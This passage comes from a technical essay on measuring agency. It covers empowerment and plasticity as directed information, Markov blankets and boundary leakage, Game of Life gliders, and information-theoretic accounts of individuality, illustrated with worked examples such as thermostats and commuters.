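With six reasons to check for, none of the six facts is observable in the coarse model. The policy "if the first reason applies, wear a coat and leave at once; if not, check the other five and wear a coat if any of them applies" combines two plans that each fit into the first minute. But on a day with no reason to wear a coat, somebody following the policy has to make all six checks before leaving, which takes sixty seconds and moves the departure into the second minute. The same argument applies to the other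 five facts. In the detailed model, each of the six is still observable to within ten seconds.

### What the tolerances cost

A failure rate requires a probability distribution, and counting environments doesn't supply one. Bulling and Jamroga consider judging a strategy by the share of the other agents' responses against which it works. They point out that this assumes every response is equally likely, which is often wrong when we have statistics about how the others behave.

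In a Cartesian frame, the count also depends on how we list the environments. If we give equal probability to three columns, rain, sun and a meteor, the meteor has a probability of 1/3. If we then split rain into drizzle and downpour, the meteor's probability falls to 1/4, even if the possible worlds don't include how hard it rains and the two new columns are identical. The exact theory lets us delete duplicate columns without changing anything. To be able to do the same with probabilities, we have to start with a distribution over the environments and add the weights of any columns we merge.

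Representing an agent over time raises a further difficulty. Externalising a decision moves it into the environment, so a distribution over the new environments must assign a probability to each of the agent's earlier choices. For example, if we treat Yosef's first digit as already chosen, we need a probability that he picked 0. We can avoid this by distinguishing opponents from chance, as probabilistic alternating-time logic does. We would require Yosef's later options to succeed often enough whichever first digit he picked, and average only over what Zoe might do.

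Choosing a distance means deciding how much each difference matters, whereas a coarse model only requires us to decide which differences to ignore. Counting a wrong coat as equal to an hour's delay was one such decision about how much a difference matters. If it counted as only five seconds' delay, a commuter who always wore a coat and left at once would match "coat in the rain, no coat otherwise" to within five seconds, while one who looked out of the window would be off by ten seconds.

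We also have to divide both kinds of tolerance among the facts an agent uses. If we don't know how the errors are related, then to ensure that a combination of a hundred facts fails less than 1 per cent of the time, we need each fact to fail less than once in ten thousand times. Under the exact definition, an agent can combine any number of facts without losing accuracy.

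## Can acting and learning be measured by degree?

A definition with a tolerance still gives a yes-or-no answer, which changes abruptly at whatever δ or ε we picked. We can also weaken the definitions using information theory, by measuring how many bits of information an agent's actions carry into what it later observes instead of asking whether it controls a fact. This measure can take any value from zero upwards.

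### Counting influence in bits

Mutual information is the amount we learn about one variable, on average, by finding out another. For two variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | X). Here H(Y), the entropy of Y, is our uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

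Suppose a person presses a red or a green button with equal probability, and a lamp then lights up red or green. If the lamp always matches the button, knowing which button was pressed removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp's colour doesn't depend on the button, the mutual information is zero. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, which leaves 0.53 bits of influence. A 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half the bit because we don't know which presses went wrong.

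If the lamp instead lights up first, in a random colour, and the person presses the matching button, the mutual information is again 1 bit, but it now measures how much the person's action depends on what they saw.

Rare accidents matter little on this scale. In the exact theory, a meteor with a probability of 0.001 takes away all the commuter's control, but a commuter who chooses at random between taking the umbrella and leaving it has an influence of 0.999 bits on the outcome. More generally, if a property is δ-controllable for some δ below 1/2, an agent that picks at random between the two options involved has an influence of at least 1 − h(δ) bits on the outcome, where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ.

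### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. For n actions followed by an observation, it is

max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. If an agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable results, its empowerment is log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes.

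Empowerment is a maximum over the distributions an agent could choose its actions from, so it measures what the agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the agent need not follow the distribution that achieves the maximum. A commuter who takes an umbrella every day has 1 bit of empowerment over it, the same as one who tosses a coin to decide. Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis distinguishes this potential influence from actual influence, which is calculated from how the agent behaves, without taking the maximum. The commuter who always takes the umbrella has zero actual influence over it.

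The number of bits also depends on what the agent can sense and how finely. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that a robot pushing a box cannot perceive its own pushing if its sensors can't register where the box is. Pushing then adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. A perfect heater that can be set anywhere from 19 to 21 degrees gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits if the thermometer shows whole degrees and log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits if it shows tenths, though the extra bits may come from differences that nobody cares about.

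In the original definition, the agent fixes all n actions in advance. Capdepuy let the agent respond to observations as it acts, which requires a measure that separates the agent's influence from its responses.

### Which way the information flows

Suppose the person presses a button at random, and the lamp lights up in the matching colour nine times in ten. The person sees the lamp and then presses the button that matches it. The two presses together share 1 bit with the lamp, because the second press always matches its colour. Part of this bit flowed from the person to the lamp, and the rest flowed from the lamp to the person.

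James Massey's directed information, introduced in 1990, tells them apart. For two sequences of n variables,

I(X₁:ₙ → Y₁:ₙ) = Σᵢ I(X₁:ᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁:ᵢ₋₁),

where X₁:ᵢ stands for X₁, …, Xᵢ, and the bar means "given". At each step, we ask how much the X's so far tell us about the new Y that we couldn't have predicted from earlier Y's.

The first press passes 0.53 bits to the lamp. The flow in the other direction is the information the lamp gives about the second press once we know the first. The first press already lets us guess the lamp's colour with 90 per cent accuracy, so the lamp adds only 0.47 bits. The two flows add up to 1 bit. James Massey and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that they always add up to the ordinary mutual information, and called this a conservation law.

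One of the two flows has to skip the current step, so that Xᵢ depends only on Y's before step i. Otherwise we count any exchange within a step twice. For a single press and a lamp that copies it, each flow would be 1 bit, although the mutual information is only 1 bit. *Directed Information* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the law in which both flows skip the current step and the exchange within a step is a third term.

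### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and neither does one that acts at random. Hadi's seminar report, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), describes an experiment with a program learning which of two slot machines pays better. The more often the program picked a machine at random instead of using what it had learned, the lower its plasticity, which reached zero when every pick was random.

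Massey's definition covers only sequences of equal length that start at the beginning. To allow any stretch of an agent's life, Abel and colleagues generalise it to a window from a to b for X and a window from c to d for Y:

I(X_a:b → Y_c:d) = Σ I(X_a:min(b,i); Yᵢ | X₁:ₐ₋₁, Y₁:ᵢ₋₁), for i from max(a, c) to d.

We measure how much each Y in its window depends on the X's that have already occurred in their window, given the X's before that window and all earlier Y's. A conservation law holds for windows too, given everything before them. The choice of window can change the result completely. In the seminar, Abel suggested that a language model may show high plasticity within one conversation and none over months in which nobody updates its weights.

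Plasticity measures response to what was unpredictable, which is not always what we mean by learning. A rat learning its way through a fixed maze has zero plasticity, because its moves determine everything it sees and its observations add no information beyond those moves. Abel and colleagues accept this result for all deterministic environments, since nothing in them could have happened differently. Their full definition takes the maximum over a set of environments, but for a set of fixed mazes that maximum is still zero, because each maze gives zero. To get a positive value, we would need a single environment that draws the maze at random.

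Noise has the opposite effect. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) computed the behaviour that maximises plasticity in a small grid with two rooms. In one room the agent controlled where it moved, while in the other every action sent it to a random square. The agent went to the random room, where it could keep reacting to unpredictable events but could learn nothing useful.

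### A shared budget

An agent and its environment have the same mathematical form. Each takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. If we swap their roles, actions become observations and empowerment becomes plasticity. So an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play cards, Alice's influence on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

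The main theorem combines this symmetry with the conservation law. Take one particular agent in one environment, a window of k observations and a window of l actions, and let |O| and |A| be the numbers of possible observations and actions at each step. Then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m, where m = min(k log₂ |O|, l log₂ |A|).

The proof uses the conservation law, which makes the sum equal to the mutual information between the two windows, given the past. That information cannot exceed the entropy of either window, and a window of k observations has an entropy of at most k log₂ |O|.

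Abel and colleagues' preprint uses b − a and d − c in place of k and l. Each of these is one too small, because a window includes both of its ends. For one press and one lamp, m would be zero, even though a lamp that copies the press gives 1 bit of empowerment. The proof still holds with the correct count.

The theorem requires the same two windows for both quantities, and one of the two flows must skip the current step, as in the conservation law. The bound is tight under mild conditions. If the environment produces random symbols and the agent copies them, plasticity can equal m, in which case empowerment must be zero.

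With the person who presses a button, sees the lamp and presses again, the sum is always exactly 1 bit:

| How often the lamp shows the wrong colour | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| half the time | 0 | 1 |

In the exact theory, no property is both controllable and observable. The first and last rows resemble its extreme cases, the all-powerful agent and the bystander. The rows between them have no exact counterpart, because under the exact definitions the lamp is neither controllable nor observable. In these rows the person has some influence on the lamp's colour and also learns something from it, and the theorem limits only the total of influence and learning.

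However, the theorem also restricts agents that the exact theory does not. The exact theory allows a commuter to both observe rain and control an umbrella, because these are different properties. Suppose the commuter sees the morning sky, decides whether to take the umbrella, and later notices whether they have it. The one action has two possibilities, so m is 1 bit. If the commuter takes the umbrella exactly when the sky is grey, plasticity is 1 bit and actual empowerment is zero, since anyone who has seen the sky already knows whether there will be an umbrella. If the commuter tosses a coin instead, plasticity is zero and actual empowerment is 1 bit. Each bit of an action counts toward plasticity if it reflects what the agent has seen, or toward actual empowerment if it is new to the world.

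This conflict concerns only what the commuter actually does. The commuter who follows the sky could have tossed a coin, so their potential empowerment is 1 bit. Adding it to their actual plasticity gives 2 bits, twice the bound. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) describes the tension by saying that an agent which fully controls its world "cannot also be surprised by it". That is true of the lamp, but the commuter faces the same bound without controlling the sky.

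Most agents are probably well below the bound. Hadi reports that Abel called the result a dilemma and not a trade-off at every point, because an agent with low empowerment and low plasticity can raise either without lowering the other. The theorem also allows an agent to have high empowerment in one window and high plasticity in the next.

### When the description leaves things out

By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes can never raise the mutual information between a single action and its outcome, because whatever we can infer about the action from the merged outcome can also be inferred from the detailed one.

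Cartesian frames behave differently. In the example of the AI that has to say whether a number is prime, its choice of option can be treated as the action and the resulting possible world as what it observes. Its options are to compute and answer correctly, compute and answer incorrectly, or make one of the two cold guesses. For either kind of number, these four options lead to four different results, so picking among them with equal probability gives an empowerment of 2 bits. If the possible worlds are described without heat, the only results left are accurate and inaccurate.

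| | Heat recorded | Heat left out |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Is primality observable? | no | yes |

The two theories disagree because mutual information measures how strongly one thing depends on another, while observability in a Cartesian frame requires that every conditional policy be available to the agent, whichever one it follows. A commuter who checks the sky but takes the umbrella regardless has a plasticity of zero, yet rain is observable because they could have followed any policy. Rain is not observable for a commuter who has every policy except taking the umbrella only in sun. But if this commuter takes it only in rain, and rain is as likely as sun, their plasticity is 1 bit.

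Over several steps, leaving out detail can raise the directed information. The commuter who follows the sky, for example, has a plasticity of 1 bit and an actual empowerment of zero. If the model leaves out the morning sky, nothing in it explains the commuter's choice. The umbrella then looks like a fresh decision, and its presence later in the day counts as information from the commuter.

| | Sky recorded | Sky left out |
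|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Actual empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Rovelli argued that agency consists in ignoring some physical links, and in this example ignoring one link turns one bit of plasticity into one bit of empowerment. Ignoring a link can also give a plainly false result. If a grey morning always means rain in the afternoon, and the later observation is of the rain instead of the umbrella, then leaving out the sky gives the commuter 1 bit of empowerment over the rain. This happens because directed information measures prediction, and it can correct for a common cause only if the model includes it.

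This contradicts a theorem in an appendix to the paper by Abel and colleagues. According to the theorem, if each coarse observation depends only on the detailed observation at the same step, the directed information from actions to coarse observations is at most that to detailed ones. The commuter example meets this condition, but coarsening raises the directed information from zero to 1 bit. The proof begins with a single action and a single observation, and there drops the conditioning on earlier observations, which in the commuter's case means the sky.

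*Directed Data-Processing Inequalities for Systems with Feedback* (Derpich and Østergaard, 2021) had already proved inequalities of this kind. For agents, a version holds over a whole history if the agent reacts only to the coarse observations. The plasticity, which is the directed information from observations to actions, is then the same for detailed and coarse observations. Merging observations can't increase their mutual information with the actions. By the conservation law, empowerment is the mutual information minus the plasticity, so it can't rise either. The result doesn't apply in the commuter example because the commuter reacts to the sky, which the coarse model leaves out.

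Plasticity is safer in this respect because merging observations can't raise it if we keep the actions as they are and count from the start of the history. At every step, the merged observations carry no more information about the next action than the detailed ones did.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

Abel and colleagues tentatively propose that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero, and they leave a full analysis for later. Abel describes a system that cannot adapt as only acting on its surroundings, and one that cannot steer as only being acted on by them.

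For example, a thermostat might read "cold" or "warm" with equal probability and turn the heater on only if it reads "cold". The next reading is warm if the heater was on and cold if it was off, except one time in ten, when somebody has opened a window or the sun has come out. The thermostat's plasticity is 1 bit because its action depends entirely on the first reading. Its actual empowerment is zero because, once we know the first reading, also knowing what the heater did doesn't help us predict the next one.

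If the thermostat is faulty and makes the wrong choice one time in ten, its plasticity falls to 0.53 bits. Its actual empowerment rises to about 0.21 bits, because the next reading depends partly on whether the thermostat made a mistake. Using actual empowerment would therefore make the faulty thermostat an agent but not the working one.

The problem affects every system that follows a fixed rule without randomness, including a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position. Lucas and Precup show that behaviour which maximises their version of plasticity can always be deterministic. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions, the maximising behaviour has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

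If we use potential empowerment instead, the working thermostat has 0.53 bits and passes. But this figure is a maximum over every controller someone could connect to the heater, so it describes the heater and the room more than the thermostat. A thermostat stuck on has the same potential empowerment and fails only because its plasticity is zero. The most sensible reading of the criterion therefore combines what the system could do with how it actually responds, and so treats the working thermostat as an agent and the stuck one as a switch.

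On this reading, a thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room when it is warm, is as much an agent as one that works. Hadi reports that Abel regards the two quantities as only part of an account of agency, which still lacks goals, intentions and internal models. The criterion also doesn't distinguish reacting from learning. The thermostat's rule never changes, so its plasticity would be zero if we measured how much its observations influence its rule, rather than its actions. Abel and colleagues mention such a variant but define plasticity by behaviour.

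Even a judgment based on actual empowerment depends on how detailed the model is. Suppose the thermostat switches at 19.5 degrees but the model records only whole degrees, rounded down. A reading of 19 then doesn't determine what the heater will do, so a deterministic thermostat can have some actual empowerment in this model.

To calculate all these figures, we also have to assume which variables are the thermostat's observations and which are its actions. If we counted the heater as part of the thermostat, the thermostat's output would be warm air instead of an electrical signal, and its empowerment and plasticity could both change. Garrabrant wanted to derive an agent's inputs and outputs instead of assuming them, but we can't calculate empowerment or plasticity without first fixing the agent's boundary.

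## When does something count as the same agent over time if its boundary leaks?

To define an agent's boundary, we have to say which part of the world is the agent at each moment. Garrabrant's account of persistence as a series of subagents doesn't help with this, because it doesn't include bodies. A body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so we can't identify it with a fixed collection of atoms. The simplest system with this problem is a moving pattern on a grid.

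### A glider and what it survives

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each update, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells end up off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape with each update and returns to its original shape after four, one cell further along a diagonal. It then shares only one "on" cell with the original pattern, and after eight updates it shares none.

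In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) worked out which disturbances a glider can survive. He defines the glider as 22 cells, made up of five "on" cells and the 17 "off" cells that touch them. The "off" cells form a kind of boundary, and he includes them because they have to be off for the pattern to continue. A glider has 16 possible configurations, since each of its two basic shapes can appear in four orientations and two mirror images. It survives an update if the result is another of the 16, so it still counts as the same glider if a disturbance reverses its direction.

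The 24 cells around the glider can be on or off in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways. Beer tried all of these arrangements on an otherwise empty grid. He found that 99.57 per cent destroy a glider in one of its two shapes, and 99.87 per cent destroy a glider in the other. The remaining 93,788 arrangements, which at least one shape survives, fall into six classes according to how the glider reacts. Two classes leave it on its normal course, and the other four push it into a configuration it would not otherwise have entered next.

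These percentages are shares of the possible arrangements and don't measure how likely the glider is to meet them. On an empty grid, it meets none and continues forever.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described survival as keeping certain essential variables within limits, as an animal does with its body temperature. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derived the limits for a glider from how its parts sustain one another. They found that which cells matter depends on the configuration the glider is about to enter, so there is no fixed list of essential variables. Some of the cells that matter lie outside the glider.

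Whether a glider has survived can also depend on how often we look. If one is destroyed and another happens to form in the same place, Beer counts the first as dead. With a model that records only every hundredth update, we might miss the gap and treat the two as one glider.

### Screening off the outside

To define a boundary exactly, we divide the variables in a model into an inside V, a boundary B and an outside E. The boundary is a Markov blanket if V and E are independent once we know B:

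P(v, e | b) = P(v | b) P(e | b).

A boundary is a Markov blanket if someone who knows its state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. In a diagram of causes, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends and its environment begins. They are central to his free energy principle, which describes living things as minimising a quantity related to how surprising their sensations are. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) consider the principle one of the broadest accounts of how perception and action form a loop.

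The glider's "off" cells form a blanket that shields its five "on" cells for one update, because all the neighbours of those five cells belong to the glider. This doesn't distinguish the glider, since any five cells are shielded by their neighbours in the same way, even in an empty part of the grid. It also doesn't ensure that the glider continues, because the next version of the glider consists of a different set of five "on" cells. In one of the glider's two shapes, for example, two cells that are currently off are about to turn on, and both touch cells outside the glider. The surroundings can therefore stop the pattern from continuing without affecting its present "on" cells.

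### Measuring a leak

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) adds time, direction and degrees to the definition. It divides the state of the world at each step into four parts: the viscera V (the inside), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, such as a person's muscles, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary, such as the eyes. Critch compares this to a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent split into viscera and a boundary.

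Boundary leakage is influence that bypasses these channels. Critch measures it with conditional mutual information, where I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X and Y share once we know Z:

- infiltration at step t is I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ);
- exfiltration at step t is I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

An X-ray that damages a brain cell counts as infiltration, but light that reaches the brain through the eyes doesn't. A brain scan is exfiltration, because the scanner's reading depends on the brain even if the person does nothing. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so he calls his concept an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

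Suppose the boundary and the outside each hold an independent fair bit. At each step the inside copies the boundary's bit, except that with probability q it copies the outside's bit instead. Someone who knows only the boundary's bit will find that the inside differs from it with probability q/2, because the inside has to copy the outside and the two bits have to differ. This leaves h(q/2) bits of uncertainty, where h is the entropy of an event with the given probability. Someone who also knows the outside's bit is uncertain only when the two bits differ, which is half the time, and then has h(q) bits of uncertainty. The infiltration is the difference:

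h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

| Probability q of copying the outside | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small q, the leak is close to q/2 bits.

Infiltration also measures how badly we predict the agent if we treat it as self-contained. Critch defines a decision rule as anything that predicts the next state of the inside and active boundary from V, A and P, ignoring the environment. One measure he suggests for a rule's error is the average number of extra bits of surprise compared with a prediction that also uses the environment. The best possible rule's error then equals the infiltration exactly. In the example with q = 0.1, the best rule is "the inside matches the boundary 95 per cent of the time", and its error is 0.052 bits per step.

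Critch also uses decision rules to define persistence. A system survives as long as the same rule keeps describing it well, and the rule must keep doing so partly because the choices it describes leave the system in a condition where it still applies. This definition allows for learning, because the inside can store what the system has learned and the rule takes the inside as an input. It also allows for some boundary crossings. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary because each opens according to its own decision rule.

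We have to combine the leaks at different steps to get a single figure for a stretch of time, and Critch leaves open whether to take an average or a maximum. An agent that leaks 0.052 bits at every step leaks 52 times as much on average as one that leaks a whole bit once in a thousand steps, but the second has the larger maximum. Neither figure measures how much damage the leak does, since a single bit can decide whether a system survives or have no effect on anything later.

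### Leaks that never happen

Leakage also depends on how much the outside varies. If the outside's bit in the example is always 0, the infiltration is zero for every q, even when q = 1 and the inside copies only the outside, because a bit that never changes has no mutual information with anything. For the same reason, a glider on an empty grid has no leakage, although almost any arrangement of cells around the glider would destroy it.

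*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that loose definitions of blankets obscure the difference between inferring from what we observe and inferring from what happens when we intervene. The two give different results for the constant bit, where we observe no leak, but the inside would change if we switched the outside's bit to 1.

We could fix this by measuring the largest leak that any probability distribution over the outside would produce, just as empowerment is maximized over distributions of actions. If the outside's bit has to be independent of the boundary's, a fair bit already gives the largest leak, so the figures in the table stay the same. But this standard is too strict for real organisms, because some conditions would kill any of them. We therefore have to decide which conditions a boundary should be able to withstand.

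### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to treating a Markov blanket as a physical thing. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. The mathematics supports the first kind, and they argue that the second requires extra assumptions that people rarely state.

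One of their examples is a simulation by Friston in which particles drift in a fluid and form a clump. Friston recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and found their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the particles are densely packed and interact only at short range. The result also depended on ignoring the mechanical forces between particles and on choosing an inside first. A different inside would have given a different blanket.

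Another example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord can fire because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain sends a command. If we take the command as the inside, the blanket that forms the patient's boundary must include the firing and also its other cause, the doctor's hammer. Otherwise, somebody who knew that the neurons had fired could infer something about the command by checking whether the hammer had struck.

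The blanket's boundary depends on which causal steps the model includes. If the model has the hammer acting directly on the neurons, the hammer is part of the blanket. If we add the tendon between them, it replaces the hammer, which seems much more sensible. But we can always add another step between the tendon and the neurons, and the boundary moves each time. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that whether two things are conditionally independent is "model-relative".

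We can say more about how leaks depend on the level of description. Suppose we measure a leak by I(V; E | B).

- If we describe the inside or the outside more coarsely and keep the boundary as it was, the leak can't grow, by the data-processing inequality.
- If we describe the boundary more coarsely, the leak can grow. For example, suppose the boundary holds two fair bits, and both the inside and the outside copy them. There is no leak, but if we record only the boundary's first bit, the inside and the outside still share the second, so the leak is 1 bit.
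- Describing the boundary more coarsely can also remove a leak. Suppose the inside and the outside are independent fair bits and the boundary records whether they match. Someone who knows the boundary and the inside can work out the outside, so the leak is 1 bit. If we leave out the boundary's record, the leak is zero.

In the last case, nothing flows between the inside and the outside. They appear connected only because the boundary depends on both, just as the spinal neurons respond to the hammer and the brain. Critch's measures avoid part of this problem because they track how the present outside affects the next inside, given the present boundary.

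I think Bruineberg and colleagues are right that a blanket belongs to a description, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Once we have chosen the variables and their probabilities, it is a matter of fact whether one set screens off another. We can't, however, use the blanket to choose the variables.

### Agents that move

Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) describes a different difficulty, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model's variables are small regions of space at particular times. A Markov blanket is then a fixed set of regions, chosen without knowing what will happen in them. This works for an agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path. But most agents move in response to what they encounter, and no fixed set of regions can contain such an agent and nothing else.

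For example, a dot starts in one of eight cells arranged in a ring. It moves one cell clockwise if a lamp is on and one cell anticlockwise if it is off. If the dot starts in cell 3, it goes to cell 4 or cell 2. A boundary around both cells always includes an empty one, and a boundary around one of them sometimes misses the dot. We can't use the lamp to choose the boundary, because a Markov blanket has to screen the inside from the outside before we know the values of any variables.

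We could use a model with a variable for the agent itself, wherever it is. But then, Demski argues, we have already found the agent and don't need a blanket to locate it.

A reader replied that a blanket can consist of variables instead of regions, such as the temperature of the agent's skin, which refer to different places at different times. Demski later added a note to the post conceding that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. In the comments, he still saw a problem with dropping that assumption. A variable that moves from place to place may not have clear causes and effects, and we need those to distinguish the boundary's inputs from its outputs. Another reader suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, so that interventions in the two models correspond.

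The glider shows that a moving boundary can be exact. Two rings of cells surround it, the first with 24 cells and the second with 32. These 56 cells and the glider's own 22 determine its next configuration, whatever the rest of the grid contains. We can therefore treat both rings as a passive boundary that travels with the glider. Critch's definition permits this, because its four parts are functions of the whole state of the world and don't have to be fixed regions. The infiltration is then zero, but this doesn't protect an agent from what comes in through the boundary itself, and nearly every arrangement of the first ring still destroys the glider.

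Demski's objection still applies to finding the boundary, because we have to locate the glider before we can say which cells surround it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm meant to do both at once. It labels each small part of a system as belonging to an object, its boundary or its environment, and the labels can change over time. In one test it follows a flame moving along a fuse whose material stays in place. We can therefore infer a moving boundary from data, although we still have to choose the data and the kind of model to fit.

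### Looking for individuals without a boundary

In 2020, David Krakauer and colleagues published *The information theory of individuality*, which starts from persistence instead of boundaries. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. To test a candidate, we compare its present state S and the environment's present state E with the candidate's next state S′. The information that S and E together give about S′ can be split in two ways:

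I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E).

Three of these terms correspond to three kinds of individuality:

- organismal individuality, I(S; S′), is how well the candidate's state predicts its own future;
- colonial individuality, I(S; S′ | E), is how much the candidate's state adds to the prediction once we know the environment;
- driven individuality, I(E; S′ | S), is how much the environment adds once we know the candidate's state.

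The three can give different results even when the candidate and the environment are each a single fair bit. In the first three rows below, the two bits are independent.

| What the candidate does | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flips its bit if the environment's bit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| keeps its own bit, which always matches the environment's | 1 | 0 | 0 |

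The driven term resembles Critch's infiltration, but it includes everything that enters from the environment, whereas infiltration leaves out what enters through the passive boundary.

We can apply these measures to any set of variables, so an individual could be spread over several places with no physical boundary around it. But adding variables to a candidate never reduces I(S; S′), so the whole world always has the highest organismal score. A search for individuals therefore needs a further rule, such as looking for candidates that score well for their size.

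Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani took another approach in 2016. They look for patterns, where a pattern specifies the values of certain variables at certain times. A pattern x is integrated if it is more probable than its parts would be by coincidence, however we split it up. We can measure this by

min log₂ [p(x) / Π p(x_b)],

where x_b are the parts of one way of splitting x, and the minimum is over all ways of splitting it into two or more parts. The pattern is integrated if the result is above zero.

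This handles the dot that follows the lamp. Suppose each starting cell is equally likely and the lamp is on half the time. The pattern "in cell 3, then in cell 4" has probability 1/16. Each of its two parts has probability 1/8, so if they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/64. The pattern is four times as likely as that, so its degree of integration is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the lamp is off, "in cell 3, then in cell 2" occurs instead, with the same degree of integration. No fixed set of cells has to contain the dot in both cases.

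### Why isn't a rock an agent?

A dot that never moves scores even higher, at 3 bits, because "in cell 3, then in cell 3" has probability 1/8. A rock also scores well on Krakauer and colleagues' measure, because its present shape predicts its future shape almost perfectly. It seems to satisfy Critch's formal conditions as well, since the rule "stay as you are" describes a rock accurately and keeps it in a state where the rule applies. Critch says that a rule's error measures how well the rule predicts a system, not how well the system makes decisions.

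*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* makes the same objection to blankets, since a rock's boundary usually lasts longer than a living thing's. A commenter replied that a hammer blow would destroy a rock but only injure a person, who can act to keep their internal state within the right limits. The point about acting is more convincing than the hammer example, because many rocks would survive things that kill people, and a glider is far more fragile than either.

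Biehl, Ikegami and Polani accept that rocks and crystals persist. They treat integrated patterns as a first step, according to Barzegar and colleagues, and then use perception, action and goal-directedness to pick out the agents among them. Barzegar and colleagues object that these criteria already rely on the kind of notion that a minimal account of agency should explain.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a preprint about a small simulated world, also separates being an object from making a difference. To test for objects, we give each detailed state a coarse label. For each label x, we start from a random state with that label and let E(x) be the most likely label after a fixed number of steps. The "idempotence defect" is the share of labels for which E(E(x)) differs from E(x), so a defect of zero means that applying E again never changes the label. In the simulation,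 the defect after two steps was 1 when the system couldn't repair itself and 0 when it could.

Tsiokos uses empowerment to test whether a system makes a difference, counting only actions the system has the resources to take. A system with only one possible action has 0 bits of empowerment, however long it lasts. Tsiokos also warns that a system following an external timetable seems to have 1 bit if we wrongly treat the timetable as something the system controls.

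The result of the object test depends on the labels and on how long we wait. If we label a glider on an empty grid by its configuration, the defect is 1 after one, two or three updates, because the configuration has changed, and 0 after four, when the original configuration returns. If the only labels are "glider" and "no glider", the defect is 0 after any number of updates. A glider fails the second test unless our model includes options that the game's rules never allow it.

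## When does a coarse model with an agent in it match the detailed one?

When people say that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a new strategy, they treat a group of people who want different things as one agent. We can test this by comparing a simple model, in which the group is a single agent, with a detailed model of its members. If both models predict the same outcomes under a range of interventions, the simple one describes the group well, and if not, we can measure how much their predictions differ.

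### Interventions in a small model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and a context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Each other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone.

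Suppose a thermostat's sensor hangs in the left half of a room. A model of a single moment has three variables: the temperature L of the left half, the temperature R of the right half, and the heater H, which is on if L is below 20 degrees. The weather sets L and R. If we see the heater on, we can infer that L is below 20. But if we switch the heater on by hand, we override its equation, so we can't infer anything about L from the heater being on.

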